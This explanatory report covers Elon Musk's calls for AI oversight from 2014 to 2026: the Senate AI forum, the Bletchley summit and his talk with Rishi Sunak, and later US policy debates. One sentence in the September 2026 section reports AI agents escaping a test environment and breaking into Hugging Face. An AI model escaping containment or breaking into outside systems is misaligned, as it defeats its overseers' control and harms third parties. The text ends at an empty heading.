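# Elon Musk's AI policy engagement in 2023–2024: the Senate AI forum, the Bletchley summit and California's SB 1047

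## Musk's position on AI risk and regulation before September 2023

Elon Musk, who heads Tesla and SpaceX, argued for government oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) on three prominent occasions between September 2023 and August 2024. Around the time of a closed forum in the US Senate, he called for a "referee" to oversee AI companies. Two months later he discussed AI safety with the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, after the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In August 2024 he endorsed SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. Much of the industry opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it.

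By the time of the Senate AI forum in September 2023, Musk had been asking for AI regulation for almost nine years. For the previous two months, he had also been running an AI company to which such regulation could apply.

In this report, existential risk means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In mid-2023 the usual example was GPT-4, from OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT.

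### Musk's roles in AI

Musk first became involved in AI as an investor. *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’* (Pastis, 2023) lists him among the early backers of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. He also invested in Vicarious, a start-up that hoped to build a machine able to think like a person. He said he invested to keep an eye on a field that might turn out to be dangerous, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014).

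In December 2015, Musk helped found OpenAI, at first a nonprofit research laboratory, and co-chaired it with Sam Altman. He and the other backers committed $1 billion but did not expect to spend most of it for years, according to the launch announcement, which the Future of Life Institute (2015) republished. Musk also gave $10 million in 2015 to the institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, according to Silicon UK (2023).

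Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. OpenAI (2018) said at the time that his departure would avoid a conflict of interest, as Tesla was doing more AI work of its own. OpenAI (2024) later wrote that in autumn 2017 he had demanded majority equity, full control and the post of chief executive in a planned for-profit company, and that he left when his co-founders refused. OpenAI was competing with Musk and defending itself against his lawsuit when it published this account, but it included emails and messages from the period. Mollman (2023) quotes Musk's complaint that he had meant OpenAI to be an open-source counterweight to Google, but it had become a closed, profit-maximising company effectively controlled by Microsoft.

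Musk bought the social network Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X in July 2023. On 12 July 2023 he announced xAI, whose stated goal was to understand "the true nature of the universe". The company had been incorporated in Nevada in March, according to The Blaze's *Elon Musk launches new AI start-up*. Musk hired staff from DeepMind and Microsoft, and named as an adviser Dan Hendrycks, a prominent AI safety researcher and director of the Center for AI Safety. In May that nonprofit had published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, quoted by Pecorin (2023) in *Schumer unveils new AI framework as Congress wades into regulatory space*. Two days after the launch, Musk said xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI, as McBride and Metz (2023) reported in *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence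 of aliens'*. xAI was formally separate from X's parent company, but Musk said it would work closely with both Twitter and Tesla, according to CMSWire.

### The first calls for oversight

Musk's earliest documented call for AI regulation dates from 24 October 2014, when an audience member asked him about AI at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology conference on aerospace. He guessed that it was humanity's biggest existential threat, and said he was "increasingly inclined to think" there should be some regulatory oversight, perhaps both national and international. He named no agency and proposed no specific rule. Nine years later, newspapers were still quoting his remark from the same session about "summoning the demon", rather than his call for oversight. His warnings from earlier in 2014, including an August tweet that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, did not call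 for government action.

In April 2023 Musk tweeted that he had used his only one-on-one meeting with President Obama to encourage AI regulation rather than to promote Tesla or SpaceX. Mollman notes that the two men had dinner in San Francisco in February 2015. The only account of what they discussed is Musk's, given eight years later.

### Regulating before the harm

Musk explained his views on AI risk and regulation at length on 15 July 2017, at the summer meeting of the National Governors Association in Rhode Island. The transcript in the e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview* contains nearly all the reasoning he used in 2023.

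Musk told the governors that regulation usually comes only after many bad things have happened and the public has protested. The government then takes years to set up an agency, over companies' resistance. He argued that society could tolerate this with cars, aircraft, drugs and food because a bad product harmed some people without destroying society as a whole, which AI might do. If nobody could recover from the first real AI disaster, rules written in response would come too late. Musk put it more bluntly in an April 2023 interview with the Fox News host Tucker Carlson, reported by National Review, saying that by the time something terrible has happened, "the AI may be in control".

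Musk also argued that a company that slows down on its own loses ground to its rivals and has to explain itself to its shareholders. Regulators can avoid this problem by telling every developer to pause at once, then letting them continue when convinced that it is safe. In 2017 he asked government for a body with the power to hold back the whole field, which was much more than he had asked for in 2014. He compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which hardly anyone wants to abolish, and added that he was against over-regulation. He had opened the session by asking some of the governors to lift the state dealership laws that stop Tesla from selling cars directly to buyers, according to AppleMagazine's *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* (2017).

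The first argument depends on the premise that AI's damage won't come in small, correctable pieces. Someone who expects that it will can be content with the usual course, and may worry that rules written in advance will target the wrong thing. Musk gave the governors little support for the premise beyond saying that he had seen the most advanced AI and that they should be concerned. The competition argument is stronger because it applies to any precaution that slows a company down, whether the danger is extinction or something much more ordinary.

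The speech drew criticism from Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, among others, and within three weeks Musk was asking for less. On a Tesla earnings call, transcribed in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (Korosec, 2017), he separated "insight" from "oversight". He said government should first understand what AI developers are doing, and only then decide which rules public safety needs. He said he was not asking anyone to stop developing AI. In March 2018, at the SXSW festival in Texas, he proposed a public body with "insight and then oversight", in the words SXSW published. In February 2020 he tweeted that every organisation developing advanced AI, "including Tesla", should be regulated by both national governments and global bodies, as Digital Trends (2020) reported.

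Musk moved between asking for a body that would observe and one that could halt a whole industry, without saying when the first should become the second. These are very different requests to make of a legislature, though they can be read as a single consistent plan that starts with observation. His 2023 call for a "referee" was unclear in the same way.

### The pause letter

In March 2023 Musk told Tesla investors that AI needed some kind of regulatory authority to make sure it served the public interest. The same month he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the most detailed set of demands he put his name to before the Senate forum.

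The signatories called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and to use the time to write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. If the laboratories could not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Apart from the pause, they wanted policymakers to set up regulatory authorities dedicated to AI, track the most capable systems and the large pools of computing power behind them, make developers liable for harm, and fund safety research. They also asked for auditing and certification, and for watermarks to help people tell synthetic material from real.

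*FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that Future of Life Institute staff wrote the letter, including this list, in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The other signatories, Musk among them, saw it only when asked to sign. The institute also narrowed the demand to the few companies able to train a system larger than GPT-4, leaving most AI research and every product already on the market unaffected. Since the amount of computation used in training is a fair proxy for a model's power, a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold.

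By early May more than 27,000 people had signed the letter, but no pause followed. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told The Guardian six months later that he had not expected one. He felt that many corporate leaders had privately wanted to stop but could not because of competition. Musk had made a similar point to the governors in 2017, though Tegmark's account rests on his impression of private talks. By then Musk was a competitor himself. He had told Carlson in April that he would create a "third option" in AI alongside Google and the partnership of OpenAI and Microsoft.

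### Washington in spring and summer 2023

In the Carlson interview, Musk also described how the agency he wanted might begin. It would start with a group that seeks insight into AI, as KTVZ quotes him, then ask the industry for its views, and then propose rules. This followed the sequence he had proposed in 2017 but gave companies a larger role.

In April 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader in the Senate, announced a framework for AI legislation. According to the Senate Democrats' *Schumer Launches Major Effort To Get Ahead Of Artificial Intelligence*, the framework would require companies to let independent experts test AI technologies before a public release or update, and to give users access to the results. Musk called the plan "good news" on Twitter, and on 26 April he met Schumer at the Capitol.

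Musk and Schumer talked for over an hour about AI, the economy and Tesla's plant in Buffalo, in Schumer's home state, according to The Hill's *Musk meets with Schumer on Capitol Hill* (2023). Neither man described a specific request afterwards, so what Musk asked for is unknown. Musk tweeted only that things which affect public safety come under regulation over time, so that companies "do not cut corners". The meeting is evidence that he had access to Schumer and backed the regulatory effort in general, but not that he backed any particular clause.

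On 12 July, the day he launched xAI, Musk joined two members of the House of Representatives for a live conversation on Twitter. He said digital superintelligence was perhaps five or six years away and needed oversight, as nuclear technology does. Ro Khanna, a Democrat, suggested a regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. Mike Gallagher, a Republican, agreed on the need for oversight but doubted that an agency could keep up with the technology, according to the International Business Times. Musk also said he had argued for AI regulation on a recent visit to China and had found interest there in an international framework, Singh and Tong reported.

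### Extinction and present harms

Critics of the pause letter argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing, such as discrimination by hiring algorithms. This criticism applied particularly to Musk. GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* (2023) describes the conflict between these concerns as a central tension in technology regulation. In *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI (118th)*, Lenhart (2023) compared that year's bills with those of the previous Congress and found that the major shift was a new framing of the debate around "near-term" and "existential" risks.

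The Future of Life Institute answered that the two were "not mutually exclusive". It listed discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power among its concerns, and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act. In autumn 2023, Tegmark added the tactical argument that people who fear loss of control would get no safety standards unless they allied with those who warn of immediate harms.

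This reply only partly answers the critics. Their point was that a legislature has time for only so many bills, even if a person can worry about two things. The objection counts against the pause much more than against the rest of the letter. Audits, liability and a competent regulator would help against a biased hiring tool as well as a runaway superintelligence, but a six-month halt to training beyond GPT-4 would have done nothing about the hiring tool, which was already on the market. The objection also counts against Musk's own rhetoric, which was mostly about the fate of civilisation, with job losses as the main present-day concern he raised.

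### The tools of regulation and the law in mid-2023

The proposals of 2023 and 2024 draw on five tools.

- Under disclosure rules, a developer has to tell the government or the public certain things about a model, such as how it was built or what safety tests found.
- Pre-release testing means checking a model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it, whether the developer, a government or another outside party does the checking.
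- Under licensing, a company may not build or release a product without official permission. Musk knew this one well from SpaceX: a launch licence, he said in remarks that the Observer-Reporter carried, takes the approval of perhaps half a dozen federal agencies or more.
- Liability means that a company has to pay for harm its product causes, usually after someone sues.
- A dedicated agency is a public body with AI as its whole job, as the FAA has aviation.

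Musk had repeatedly called for an AI regulatory agency in his own words. He had endorsed liability and outside audits by signing the March 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments". He had recommended licensing mostly by analogy, although in 2017 he described a system very similar to it, in which regulators would let companies proceed once satisfied.

None of these tools specifically bound developers of frontier models in mid-2023, in the United States or in Britain. Congress had held hearings and considered proposals but had passed no statute. In July the White House had secured voluntary commitments from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others, which the law firm Arnold & Porter (2023) described as self-regulation. The British government had promised in a March white paper to avoid heavy-handed legislation and rely on existing laws. Consumer protection, data protection and discrimination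 law already applied to AI products, and some American states and cities had rules for narrow uses; New York City began enforcing one on automated hiring tools that July. But a company in either country could train and release a model stronger than GPT-4 without a licence, and without first showing a regulator whether or how it had tested the model.

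## The Senate forum of September 2023 and the call for a referee

On 13 September 2023 Chuck Schumer gathered 22 guests in the Senate's Kennedy Caucus Room to discuss AI. It was the first of nine closed meetings, called AI Insight Forums, which he hosted with a fellow Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The guests included Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Bill Gates. Civil rights and labour groups also took part, but about 60% of the guests were well-known figures from big technology companies, according to Miller's *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (2023).

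Each guest had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice, and Schumer and Rounds then led a discussion, as Jalonick and O'Brien reported in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* (2023). More than 60 senators attended but could not ask questions. Schumer kept out the press and the public, so outsiders know about the discussion from official statements, guests' remarks to reporters and leaks.

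In his prepared speech, *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, Schumer warned that if Congress waited until AI had taken hold in society, it would be too late. Musk had made much the same argument to the governors in 2017. Schumer offered no bill. He wanted senators to "listen and learn" first and then leave the lawmaking to their committees.

### What Musk said outside the room and inside it

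During a break, Musk told reporters that the key point was "really that it's important for us to have a referee". Fox Business' *Musk says AI industry needs a 'referee'* (2023) reports that he compared AI to sport, where games are better when someone makes sure the players obey the rules and play fairly. He thought the United States would probably have a separate AI agency at some point, like the FAA or the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone networks. He said Congress was "not yet" ready to regulate AI sufficiently. He put the chance that AI kills everyone above zero, but low.

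Axios' *Musk, other tech giants agree legislation needed to regulate AI*, citing CNBC, reports that Musk also called for a federal department of AI. In the remarks from that day that Fox Business quotes, he only predicted that there would be an agency. He probably wanted one, since he had often asked for one before.

The account of what Musk told the senators comes mostly from one unnamed person in the room, who spoke to Bloomberg. According to *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword* (Edgerton, 2023), he spoke off the cuff. He said senators should worry about "deeper AI", not self-driving cars, and about data centres so large that they would be visible from space, with a level of intelligence that is hard to comprehend now. He also said he had raised these risks with officials in China. Other attendees gave a similar account, telling Jalonick and O'Brien that Musk and the former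 Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had brought up existential risk.

Edgerton takes "deeper AI" to mean deep learning, the technique of training large artificial neural networks on data. That reading doesn't quite work, since self-driving cars use deep learning too. Musk more likely meant very large general-purpose systems, which would explain the data centres. That definition would exclude Tesla's cars and include xAI, at least once xAI has a model big enough to matter. In 2020, Musk had wanted regulation for every organisation developing advanced AI, "including Tesla".

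None of these leaks includes Musk asking the senators for a referee, though he may well have done so. He described the idea to reporters as the main point of the meeting, not as his own proposal, and he never said what powers the referee should have.

### Insight first, law last

Musk told reporters that regulation should begin with a group whose task is to understand the situation, rather than by "jumping in at the deep end and making rules". He didn't say who would appoint this group or whether companies would have to answer its questions. If they didn't, the group would depend on what the companies chose to tell it.

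In Musk's version, the stage after insight is proposed rules. The industry then raises objections, the parties reach "sort of a consensus", and the result becomes law or regulation. American agencies already work in much the same way. They publish a draft rule, take comments and issue a final version. But Congress must first pass a statute giving an agency that power, a step that Musk leaves out and at which most proposals for new agencies fail.

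Waiting for the industry to agree is also a problem, because it gives companies something like a veto. An agency could instead hear their objections and overrule them. In 2017 Musk had complained to the governors that agencies take years to set up because companies resist. His 2023 sequence made industry agreement a middle step and set no deadline, although he had said in July that superintelligence might be five or six years away.

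Still, there is a decent case for starting with insight, since a period of study helps guard against rules that target the wrong thing. By Miller's account, few people at the forum thought Congress could have drafted a detailed bill that autumn. Young, one of the hosts, wanted to look first for places where existing law failed to cover AI, and warned against overregulation in Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Host First “AI Insight Forum” with Tech Leaders* (2023). But a legislature can stop after the study, and nothing in Musk's sequence would have prevented that.

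The sports analogy doesn't fit Musk's proposal well. A referee applies rules that someone else has already written, and frontier developers had almost none. The closest equivalent was a set of voluntary, nonbinding commitments that the White House had collected from seven companies in July and from eight more on the day before the forum. Most of the sequence Musk described involved writing rules, which in sport is the league's job. His comparison with the FAA was better, because the FAA both makes rules and enforces them.

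Players accept a referee because the rules bind their opponents too, so the analogy captures Musk's old argument about competition in a friendlier form. It fits his main fear, that AI could kill everyone, much less well. A referee keeps a contest fair between the players, but nearly everyone AI would kill has no part in the contest. A referee can also stop the game. Musk had asked for regulators to have that power in 2017 and had signed the pause letter six months before the forum, but he did not mention the power to stop to the reporters in Washington.

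### A show of hands

Schumer asked his guests whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. In *TRANSCRIPT*, the published text of his remarks outside the room, he said that "every single person" raised a hand. Musk remembered it as "almost everyone". Reporters weren't in the room to count, but the difference hardly matters, because the question was so broad that a guest could say yes and still oppose nearly any particular rule.

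If Schumer's count is correct, Arvind Krishna of IBM raised his hand, yet in the discussion he opposed the licences that some other companies favoured. Zuckerberg brought up open-source models, which anyone can download and run, and told reporters that they "level the playing field". Licensing would be awkward for a company that gives its models away, as Meta had done with Llama 2 in July. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, who studies algorithmic bias and was the only academic on the guest list, said she tried to direct attention to harm that AI was already doing. Some guests wanted a new AI agency, while others preferred to rely on existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Schumer called the agency "one of the biggest questions we have to answer".

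Even "a role for government" could mean spending. Speaking outside the room, Schumer went straight from the show of hands to the need for public money, and mentioned a guest who wanted $32 billion for innovation.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who attended the second forum in October, took a kinder view. He told Miller that the vote had set a baseline, so people could move on to what the rules should be and how to make them. This is partly fair, but the baseline was not new. Altman had told Congress in May that regulation was "essential", and Musk had been saying so since 2014.

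Confino (2023) wrote in *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy* that the guests' recommendations "largely tracked with their companies' interests". Musk is harder to fit into this pattern than Zuckerberg, because an agency like the FAA would have regulated xAI along with everyone else. But a slow sequence that began with study would also have given xAI, which had launched two months earlier, plenty of time to catch up before any rules were in place. His remarks are consistent with either self-interest or a sincere belief in regulation. He had described roughly the same sequence in 2017, long before he had an AI company to protect, so self-interest is at most part of the explanation.

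### The argument over the closed door

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, did not attend the forum, which he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". He objected to asking "the biggest monopolists in the world" for advice on laws about their own products, and to doing it in private. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who attended, complained that senators could not ask questions. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit critical of the industry, estimated the attendees' combined net worth at $550 billion and doubted that such a group could represent the public.

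Hawley boycotted the forum, where Musk called for a referee, but he had an alternative. The day before, he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had proposed a new federal body that would license high-risk AI systems and could audit them for harm before granting a licence. Of the ideas circulating that week, this came closest to a referee with real powers.

Schumer argued in his defence that the subject was highly technical and that senators needed to hear from experts. He called the guest list "very balanced" and said that later forums might be open to the public. According to Confino, he also compared the process with the one that produced the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. But that law provided around $280 billion, much of it to help companies make semiconductors in America, and consulting an industry about money it will receive is quite different from consulting it about restrictions it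 will have to obey.

The argument from expertise is better, but it justifies inviting the executives, not meeting them in private. Executives and researchers had been testifying on AI in open hearings all year. The usual reason for privacy is candour, and Schumer did say that the guests had talked to each other "unvarnished". But privacy also meant that nobody could later hold a guest to what he had said. Three years on, Musk's message to more than 60 senators is known mainly from one anonymous person's summary.

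### A federal regulator, 2023 to 2026

Schumer had held the other eight forums, on subjects from copyright to national security, by 6 December 2023. Musk attended none of them. The eighth of the nine dealt with "doomsday scenarios", and Schumer opened it by giving each of the 17 guests thirty seconds to state the probability that advanced AI would end in disaster. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in the matter. The guests also discussed regulatory bodies that day. Rounds then said it was time for the committees to step in.

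During the series, the four hosts introduced the Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act of 2023. It would have paid outsiders to find flaws in AI systems and commissioned reports, including one on AI regulation in finance, but would not have set up a regulator. In May 2024 the same four senators published a roadmap for AI policy. They asked for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence, the figure Schumer had heard at the first forum, and again left the lawmaking to the committees. They did not propose an AI agency, and after eight months the Senate had not moved past the insight stage of Musk's sequence.

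By early September 2026 Congress had still not adopted broad rules for AI, according to Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026), though several states had passed their own laws. The limited federal oversight came from the White House. In August the Trump administration began a voluntary review of some frontier models before release, which may give officials access to a model for up to 30 days. Altman confirmed that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model. The administration has kept the review framework secret.

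This arrangement resembles a referee in some ways. Officials see the most capable models before the public does, and companies seem reluctant to refuse. But developers can't read the rules and have no legal duty to take part. The administration did not plan this arrangement. It had publicly resisted anything like "an FDA for AI", but fear of AI-assisted cyberattacks led it to improvise regulation twice in the summer of 2026, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes.

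The AI company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked for far more. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, calls for giving the government legal authority to block dangerous models, with fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) judged that this went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. In September, officials were still debating a milder idea, an AI body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to Curi (2026) in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*. FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision, so an AI version would be much closer to Musk's referee than anything Congress has considered since Hawley and Blumenthal's plan.

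David Sacks, an outside adviser to President Trump on AI, opposed any new regulator. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that he called it "a DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices known for their queues, and argued that models would wait in line for approval while China, which would not adopt the same constraints, moved ahead. The objection about queues applies to licensing, but has little force against a body that audits companies or intervenes only when a test finds something dangerous. The objection about China is harder to answer, because Musk argued that a regulator would free companies from having to race each other, and an American regulator can do this only for companies within its reach.

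### Musk's two statements of September 2026

On 1 September 2026 Musk spoke by video to technology ministers and officials from the G20 countries at a meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. The American hosts wanted the other members to hold back on AI rules and not to create new regulators, according to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026). Musk was the first invited speaker and spoke partly about a coming electricity shortage and his estimate that AI would enlarge the world economy by 20–30%, according to ABC11's *G20 Innovation Ministerial talks spotlight AI, data centers* (2026).

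Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, asked Musk what foreign governments should and should not do. Musk answered that they need an environment "relatively free of regulation", in which new things are "default legal as opposed to default illegal". He said that the European Union did the opposite, which slowed progress, according to Axios.

The question was about new technology in general, so the answer may not be his full view on frontier AI. He has also complained about over-regulation for as long as he has asked for AI oversight, and he did both in the same session with the governors in 2017. "Default legal" means that a product goes out first and a rule follows if something goes wrong. That is compatible with a public body that only observes AI companies, but not with the FAA, the agency he repeatedly cited as a model. The FAA must certify a new airliner before it can legally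 carry passengers, and Musk's 2017 proposal for AI worked the same way. He told the governors that year that waiting for something to go wrong before regulating was tolerable for cars and food but not for AI.

Eleven days later, Musk backed a slowdown. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", which urged AI developers to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Amodei was worried about models that help to build their successors faster than companies can learn to control them. Amodei also pointed to an incident that summer in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Musk replied on X within hours that "Dario is right."

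Amodei wanted developers to slow down rather than stop, leaving more time between major advances to test each new model properly, as Wheatley explains in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). He promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access to Anthropic that employees have, urged other companies to do the same, and supported common safety standards and some form of cooperation with government. Altman agreed and committed OpenAI to the same kind of evaluation. Musk made no commitments for xAI in the reply quoted in Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*.

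Musk's two September positions are compatible, since someone can want governments to leave new technology alone and still hope that the few companies at the frontier will agree to slow down. But in 2017 Musk argued that competition defeats voluntary restraint. If he still believes that, agreeing with Amodei implies a need for a public body with the power to hold companies to a common pace, and Musk did not ask for one on either occasion.

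## The Bletchley summit and the conversation with Rishi Sunak, November 2023

Seven weeks after the Senate forum, Musk again argued for a referee, this time in Britain at two events that people often confuse. He attended the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime code-breaking centre. On the evening of 2 November he spoke with Rishi Sunak before an audience of business leaders at Lancaster House in London. This conversation was not part of the summit and produced no commitments. It was not broadcast live, according to The Irish News (2023), but appeared afterwards on X, which Musk owns.

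### What the summit agreed on testing

On the first day 28 countries, including China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "catastrophic" harm from AI, as Seal reported in *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’* (2023). A smaller group reached the agreement on testing on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the European Union and ten countries, not including China, along with ten AI organisations: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

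The participants agreed that frontier models need to be checked for dangerous abilities before and after release, especially those that threaten national security and public safety. Developers remained responsible for designing and running safety tests. Governments accepted an "increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders also test the models built in their countries. Britain launched the AI Safety Institute, a government body whose first task was to prepare tests for the next generation of models, including those due in 2024.

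None of this was binding. The participants "recognised" and "acknowledged" certain points, and governments "plan" to take further steps "depending on their circumstances". No company promised to hand over a particular model, and nobody settled what would happen if a model failed a test. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, overstates what the companies agreed to by listing among the results an agreement "for developers to submit their models to testing". In the UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Sunak called the agreement historic and argued that companies should not "mark their own homework". But in the same release, Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, warned that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

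At Bletchley Park, xAI and its rivals still conceded that government had a role in ensuring that someone other than the developer tests a model. This was more specific than the show of hands in Washington, which had established only that government had some role in regulating AI.

### An observer with an alarm

Musk told reporters on the first day that he hoped for an independent "third-party referee" that could watch the leading AI companies and "at least sound the alarm". This was the weakest version of the referee he had yet described, because it could only monitor and warn. He said he didn't know what fair rules would be, "but you've got to start with insight before you do oversight", James reported for Reuters. He also mentioned a concern that governments could "jump the gun on rules", according to DW's *AI*.

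The next evening, Sunak asked Musk what governments should do about the risks. According to the transcript published by Skeptic, Musk answered that governments have a role wherever public safety is at stake. He said most software doesn't threaten public safety, because a crashed phone app is not a catastrophe, but digital superintelligence does. Musk said he dealt with regulators all over the world and disagreed with probably less than one percent of their rules. He said people in Silicon Valley who had never had a regulator feared that one would be annoying. He agreed that "it will be annoying", but thought experience had shown that "having a referee is a good thing".

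Few people would dispute the public-safety test, partly because Musk applied it only to the easy cases, a phone app and a superintelligence. Every model that a government could examine in 2024 fell between the two. He did not say who would decide that a model had become dangerous enough to need a referee, or on what evidence.

Sunak then asked whether governments could build up expertise fast enough. Musk estimated that AI was becoming at least five times more capable every year, perhaps ten times, and said government wasn't used to moving at that speed. But he thought insight and the ability to "highlight concerns to the public" would be "very powerful", even without firm rules or any means of enforcement. Sunak, whose government had promised to avoid heavy-handed legislation, replied that he hoped to do better than that.

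Publicity can discipline a company that fears for its reputation, but it has less effect on one that doesn't mind the attention. It also works only if the observer has access and is free to talk afterwards, and the testing agreement guaranteed neither condition. Governments planned to share results with other countries where a model would be used, when they could do so safely, but did not promise to publish them.

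### China's part

Sunak had faced criticism for inviting China, and asked Musk what he thought. Musk said including China was "essential" and that the whole effort would be "pointless" without it. The objection he heard most often to any AI regulation was that China would ignore the rules and "jump into the lead", but he believed China was willing to take part, and cited his talks with its leaders earlier that year.

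That standard is too strict. It would also make the testing agreement pointless, since xAI had joined it the same day but China had not. A government that tests the models its own companies build can protect people from some dangers whatever China does. China's absence matters much more for a slowdown, where Musk's old argument about competition applies. His evidence that China was willing was those private talks and its attendance at the summit. He was less hopeful on X, where he posted a cartoon that appeared to show Britain, America, Europe and China warning about the risks of AI while secretly hoping to develop it first, according to The Irish Times' *AI will render all jobs obsolete, Elon Musk tells AI safety summit*.

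Talks between the United States and China came later and remained vague. After meeting Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, President Trump said they had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails", and China's foreign ministry announced that it had agreed to a dialogue on AI, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #73*. Before the two presidents met again in September, experts thought a sweeping AI deal unlikely, Ruberry reported in *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* (2026).

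### Open models, jobs and off switches

Sunak also raised open-source models, which some people at the summit feared would help criminals and terrorists. Musk said open models trailed closed ones by 6 to 12 months. If AI improves fivefold in a year, a model a year behind is five times worse, and he thought this "might be an OK situation". He had a slight bias towards openness because people could at least see what was going on. But he said this visibility was limited, since a neural network is a "gigantic file of inscrutable numbers" that people can test but can't read. He expected open models to approach human intelligence eventually and admitted he did not know what to do about it.

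His estimate has held up, since the best open models in late 2026 are still some months behind the best closed ones. But the lag seems less reassuring than he found it, because the harm a model can do depends on its abilities, and a better closed model doesn't reduce them. If a closed model becomes able to help people make a weapon, a lag of 6 to 12 months means that anyone may be able to download the same ability within a year. A referee who spots the danger in the closed model has about that long to prepare, and nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it.

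Musk predicted that "there will come a point where no job is needed". He expected people to work only for personal satisfaction and live on a "universal high income". Sunak had just described AI as a co-pilot that helps people do their jobs, but he did not raise the difference. DatacenterDynamics complained that Musk did not explain how such a world would come about. Someone would own the machines that do all the work, and a referee who checks models for danger would have no say in how the owners share the proceeds.

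The most concrete safety measure of the evening was a cut-off for robots. Musk said a humanoid robot "can basically chase you anywhere", so it should have a "hardwired local cut-off that you can't update from the Internet", as quoted in Euronews' *Elon Musk and Rishi Sunak discuss 'disruptive force' of AI* (2023). A spoken keyword, for instance, could put the robot into a safe state. He reasoned that if a company can change a safeguard over the internet, someone else can override it the same way. He was less worried about cars because people can escape a Tesla by running up a flight of stairs, according to IoT World Today's *Elon Musk Calls AI Force for Good at AI Safety Summit*. Sunak said the summit had also discussed off switches, The Independent reported.

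An inspector could check for a cut-off like this, and the rule would have applied to Tesla, which was developing a humanoid robot. The rule does not apply well to the systems the summit was about, because a language model may run as thousands of copies in several data centres, with no single switch for a bystander to reach.

### A deferential interview and a modest success

Gray, in *The banality of Elon’s chat with Rishi*, found the conversation "essentially banal" and wrote that questions from business people in the audience brought it back to growth and "regulatory guardrails". Sunak's main headline from the evening was that critics called him "out of touch" for suggesting that more people should give up regular pay to start companies (LBC, *Sunak branded ‘out of touch’ for saying people should give up pay*, 2023).

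Gill, who writes for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, called the interview "oddly deferential". He objected that Sunak had let Musk's claims about optional work and AI friendship pass unchallenged and had sought Musk's approval for inviting China, all on Musk's own social network. This criticism seems fair, since in Skeptic's transcript Sunak never asks what powers the referee should have, or whether xAI would let the new institute test Grok, the company's first chatbot, which it released to a few users within days.

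Gill was kinder about the summit, crediting it with the testing agreement, the permanent institute, a scientific report on AI risk led by Yoshua Bengio and a series of further summits. He thought that two weeks earlier this would have looked like the upper end of what was plausible. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* judged the summit a substantive contribution to AI governance, "perhaps unlike" the conversation. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Ciaran Martin argued that the summit had "moved the world forward on AI safety".

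The institute is the best evidence for this view. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. Both companies agreed to the tests, which the institute had no legal power to require.

### xAI's record on its own promises

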